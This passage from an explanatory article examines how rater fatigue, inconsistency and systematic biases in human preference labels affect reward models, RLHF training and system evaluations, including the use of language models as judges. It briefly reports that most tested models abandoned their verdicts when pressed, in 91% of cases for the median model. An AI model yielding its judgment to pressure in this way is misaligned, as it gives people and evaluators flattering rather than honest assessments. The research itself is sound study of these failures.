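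If errors are random, the choice of session length depends mostly on cost. The half-hour and hour-long batches in the earlier example produced 25.5 and 31.7 new labels per paid hour. Suppose the flip rate is 10% in the first half-hour and 15% in the second. For nearly even pairs, the longer batch's 31.7 labels are as informative as about 27.9 labels from the shorter one, so the longer batch is still better value. The shorter batch is better only if the flip rate in the second half-hour exceeds about 18%.

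### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not remove a bias that tired raters share. Suppose raters pick the longer answer in 10% of comparisons without properly comparing the two. If the answers are equally good and the other choices split evenly, the longer one wins 55% of the time. The margin of sampling error is about ten percentage points either way with 100 labels and about one with 10,000, but in both cases the estimate is centered on 55% instead of 50%.

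The shortcut can also reverse a preference, which random flips cannot do if they affect fewer than half of the labels. If attentive raters would choose the shorter answer 54% of the time, the shortcut lowers that answer's share of recorded wins to 48.6%.

Across thousands of pairs about different subjects, length helps predict raters' choices, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. In the example, the longer of two equally good answers would score about 0.20 points higher. Training can then magnify this difference. In the idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, a reward difference of Δr multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, a difference of 0.20 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about seven.

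A habit of picking the first answer is less harmful, as long as the software shows the answers in random order. The reward model isn't given each answer's position on the screen, so it cannot learn this shortcut. If a rater picks the first answer without reading in 10% of comparisons, about half of those picks will be wrong, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. The habit becomes a bias only if one kind of answer, such as the newer model's, appears first more often.

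Methods designed for noisy labels may fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping them to favour shorter answers. When at least 20% of labels were flipped to favour shorter answers, Dr. DPO, a method that explicitly allows for mislabelled pairs, did worse than ordinary DPO.

The paper's own method held up better. It gives less weight to pairs whose ranking could easily change if the model changed slightly. But this is a weak way to find individual mistakes. In a test where 20% of the labels were flipped at random, only 30% of the pairs with the lowest weights had flipped labels.

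### Training on damaged labels

Several experiments have deliberately corrupted preference labels to measure the effect on training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped up to half the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models of two sizes. With 10% of labels swapped, the models' accuracy in choosing the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, halved at about 16% swapped labels in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

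A reward model trained on less reliable choices should be less certain, so a smaller margin is not necessarily a fault. To test the practical effect, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded that answer. The benefit of having more answers to choose from shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%, when the labels contained no information. However, this test measures closeness to the original reward model, whose scores may not match what people prefer.

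Wu also found that the models' scores depended more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped. (The two figures seem to use different measures of correlation, so the size of the increase is uncertain.) Even random errors may therefore make a reward model depend more on superficial features.

In Wu's experiment, swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is worrying because close pairs need the most careful reading, so tired raters may well make most of their mistakes there. But Wu swapped every label in each group, whereas a rater who guessed would get only about half wrong, so fatigue should do much less harm than the experiment suggests.

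*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model could still learn a good deal when half of its training labels were arbitrary. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. An arbitrary label is correct about half the time, so making half the labels arbitrary is equivalent to flipping roughly 25% of them.

Labeling mistakes do much more harm in some tasks than in others. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people comparing video game clips got 5% to 10% of their labels wrong. Simulated mistakes at those rates made little difference in most games but did serious damage in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

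Comparisons can also get harder as a model improves, because its answers become more alike. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained simulated figures to stand, walk and run, using either the majority choice of 50 people or labels calculated from the task's true scoring rule. Both kinds of label worked about equally well until the last round of feedback. After that round, on the standing task, figures trained on people's choices reached 61% of the score achieved by training directly on the rule, while those trained on calculated labels reached 96%.

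Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the behaviours look similar. This may be because the raters shared an idea of standing well that differed from the scoring rule. Random lapses are probably not the main reason, since a majority vote of 50 people cancels out many of them. Training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully help, as one would expect if the raters made the same errors.

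### Raters who contradict themselves

Real raters are often inconsistent, but few studies can explain why. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined two datasets in which people had scored chatbot answers or the harmfulness of prompts. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This person may have been careless, or may have found it hard to form a firm opinion about such a greeting.

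In the second dataset, people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 29% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points.

For 18.6% of prompts, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Raters with above-median inconsistency gave prompts harm scores about 13 points lower than other raters did, so their errors did not cancel out. A reward model trained on everyone's labels could therefore become more permissive than one trained only on the consistent raters' labels.

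But the 18.6% figure is not an error rate. Consistent raters may hold stricter views, so removing inconsistent raters changes whose opinions count. Raters who score nearly everything close to 100 also have less room to be inconsistent than those who use the middle of the scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

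They argue that inattention cannot fully explain the inconsistency, because it also occurred among people who passed attention checks. But a person can pass a check and lose concentration ten minutes later. Differences in background, politics and personality explained little of the inconsistency, so temporary states such as tiredness could explain some of it. The analysis does not show whether people became less consistent as they worked.

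Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether some pairs of answers are simply hard to judge. They asked 33 students to judge 720 pairs both by scoring each answer separately and by choosing the better one. Two people judged each pair. Pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format usually did not in the other, and the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2.

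The same person's scores and choices agreed 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a possible result, which is about as often as two different people made the same choice (59%). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to depend on the occasion or the format, not on lasting differences between people or pairs. Part of it is chance, though, because one careless answer can make two raters disagree. The study did not test whether tiredness contributed.

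Raters are unlikely to catch these errors themselves. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the software secretly swapped the answers, so that the one they had rejected appeared as their choice. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. Asking raters to confirm or justify their choices is therefore a poor way to find mistaken labels.

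### Rater state shift

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater state shift" for a lasting, systematic change in a rater's condition during the work. They propose that sustained stress could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. For example, people who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. A chatbot trained on their choices might then give distressed users that kind of answer.

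In their model, if a fraction f of the labels comes from people in the altered state, and that state changes the chance of choosing a comforting answer by δ, the average preference for comforting answers shifts by f × δ. If 20% of labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the preference in an otherwise even pair shifts from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce this shift.

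Raters who share an employer, schedule and workload may also make similar errors, so each additional rater adds less new information. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and their answers have a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide as much information as only about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes any average less precise, but it does not change the three-point shift.

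All of these figures are hypothetical. Most evidence that this kind of work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that such strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that it does and list ways to test this. The most direct test would compare raters' preferences with their past exposure to distressing material, but only the companies hold the exposure records. The hypothesis also concerns sustained strain, which may have different effects from an hour of tedious comparisons.

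### No direct test of time on task

No published study appears to have linked raters' time on task to the behaviour of a model trained on their labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that fatigue can make choices less reliable, but does not estimate by how much. Mortágua trained small classifiers on labels from simulated annotators, so the harm from fatigue was an assumption. Abdulmumin and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on their Setswana tweets, but pooled the early and late labels.

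*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the screen layout used for labeling affected the performance of models trained on the labels. It collected new labels for hateful and offensive tweets using five layouts, then trained separate models on the labels from each. A similar experiment could vary annotators' time on task instead of the layout.

Researchers could give the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one in its first half-hour of work and the other after two hours without a break. Both groups would need the same training and practice, and would need to work at similar times of day. The researchers would then train one reward model on each set of labels, repeating the training several times because results vary from run to run.

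Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the difference, since swapping 10% of labels in Wu's experiment lowered it by less than a point. The researchers should also check whether the models trained on late labels give higher scores to long, flattering or permissive answers. Finally, they would train a language model with each reward model and compare the language models' answers.

### Comparing two systems

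Time on task can lead to a wrong result more directly in evaluation, because no training comes between the ratings and the decision. Suppose scores drift upwards by 1.09 points an hour, as Thomas and colleagues found at Bing. If judges rate system A at the start of a session and an equally good system B two hours later, B will score about 2.2 points higher, and that difference could decide which system looks better. This is only a rough estimate, because the drift reversed overnight, and differences between hours of the day could create a larger bias.

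Such a comparison can easily happen by accident. Thomas and colleagues note that a company may score its existing system first and collect new labels later, once an experimental system returns pages nobody has rated. The two systems' scores then come from different hours, days or even years.

Averaging over more raters does not remove the false lead if they all rate B later. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 1,000 independent ratings of each system, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so a false lead of 2.2 points is borderline significant. With 10,000 ratings each, the standard error falls to 0.35 points and the same lead looks conclusive.

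Interleaving the two systems' answers throughout each session keeps drift from biasing the comparison. In the order A, B, B, A, each system's average position is 2.5, so a steady drift adds the same amount to both average scores and cancels out in the difference. Giving each rater a separate random order also balances an uneven drift, such as one that starts after an hour, but only on average. Simple alternation would always put B one place behind A, though this would hardly matter at Bing's rate of 0.013 points per label.

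A company that wants to compare a new system's scores with an old system's can have raters rescore a sample of the old system's answers alongside the new ones. Thomas and colleagues similarly recommend releasing all systems' work at the same time and including some of the same items in different batches.

Interleaving cannot remove a bias that favours one system's style. If tired raters prefer longer answers and system B writes longer ones, B will gain an advantage late in the session even if A's answers appear equally often. Evaluators can check for this by comparing B's lead early and late in the session. If the lead grows, the early ratings may be a better guide, although raters might also be learning to notice real strengths in B's answers.

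Showing both answers side by side avoids a drift in overall generosity, since the rater judges them together, but it introduces a bias towards one side of the screen. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained judges two copies of a search results page, one with a glaring green background that made it hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced judges comparing ordinary pages, placing a page on the left raised preference for it by about 2%. Putting each system on the left in half of its comparisons cancels this advantage.

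### Models as judges

Many developers now use a language model instead of a person to compare answers. A model does not tire, and it can judge each pair in a fresh conversation, so earlier judgments need not affect later ones. This removes drift with time on task, but other biases remain.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) cites research showing that a model's labels can depend on the order of the options in its instructions. When a model is the judge, evaluators can run every comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and record a tie if the verdict changes. Doing this with people would double their work, and they could remember their first verdict.

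Length is harder to deal with. AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses a language model as the judge, reports both an ordinary win rate and one adjusted for length. In *Learning Where It Matters*, two training methods, Dr. DPO and SimPO, ranked differently on the two measures. With 20% of the training labels flipped, Dr. DPO had the higher adjusted win rate, at 27.4% to SimPO's 25.1%. SimPO had the higher ordinary win rate, at 24.6% to Dr. DPO's 23.3%.

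A judge's verdict may also depend on the rest of the conversation. Wu tested 15 models released in 2024 and 2025 by asking them to choose an answer and then pressing them to change it. Among the 13 with usable results, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time. A pipeline that asks a judge to reconsider its verdict could therefore introduce new errors, though newer models may be less susceptible to this pressure.

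Using several model judges does not necessarily cancel their biases. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models agreed with one another more than people did, but agreed only moderately with people about which answer was better. If all the judges favour long answers, their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

Developers usually check a model judge against human labels, which may contain the bias they hope to avoid. Suppose tired raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A judge that always chose the longer answer would agree with them on 55% of such pairs, and one that chose at random would agree on 50%, so the biased judge would score higher on the check.

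Letting a model help the human raters can make the check even less independent. Schroeder and colleagues asked 410 people to label quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model. People often accepted the suggestions, and when the researchers scored the model against the resulting labels, its measured performance rose significantly. The suggestions did not save time. In the main comparison, people took 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the extra time went on rating the suggestions.

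The human labels used to check a judge should therefore come from people who have recently rested, work without a model's suggestions and see the answers in random order. The set should include pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, because a judge that merely prefers longer answers will get those pairs wrong, as will a human rater who has begun to use the same shortcut.
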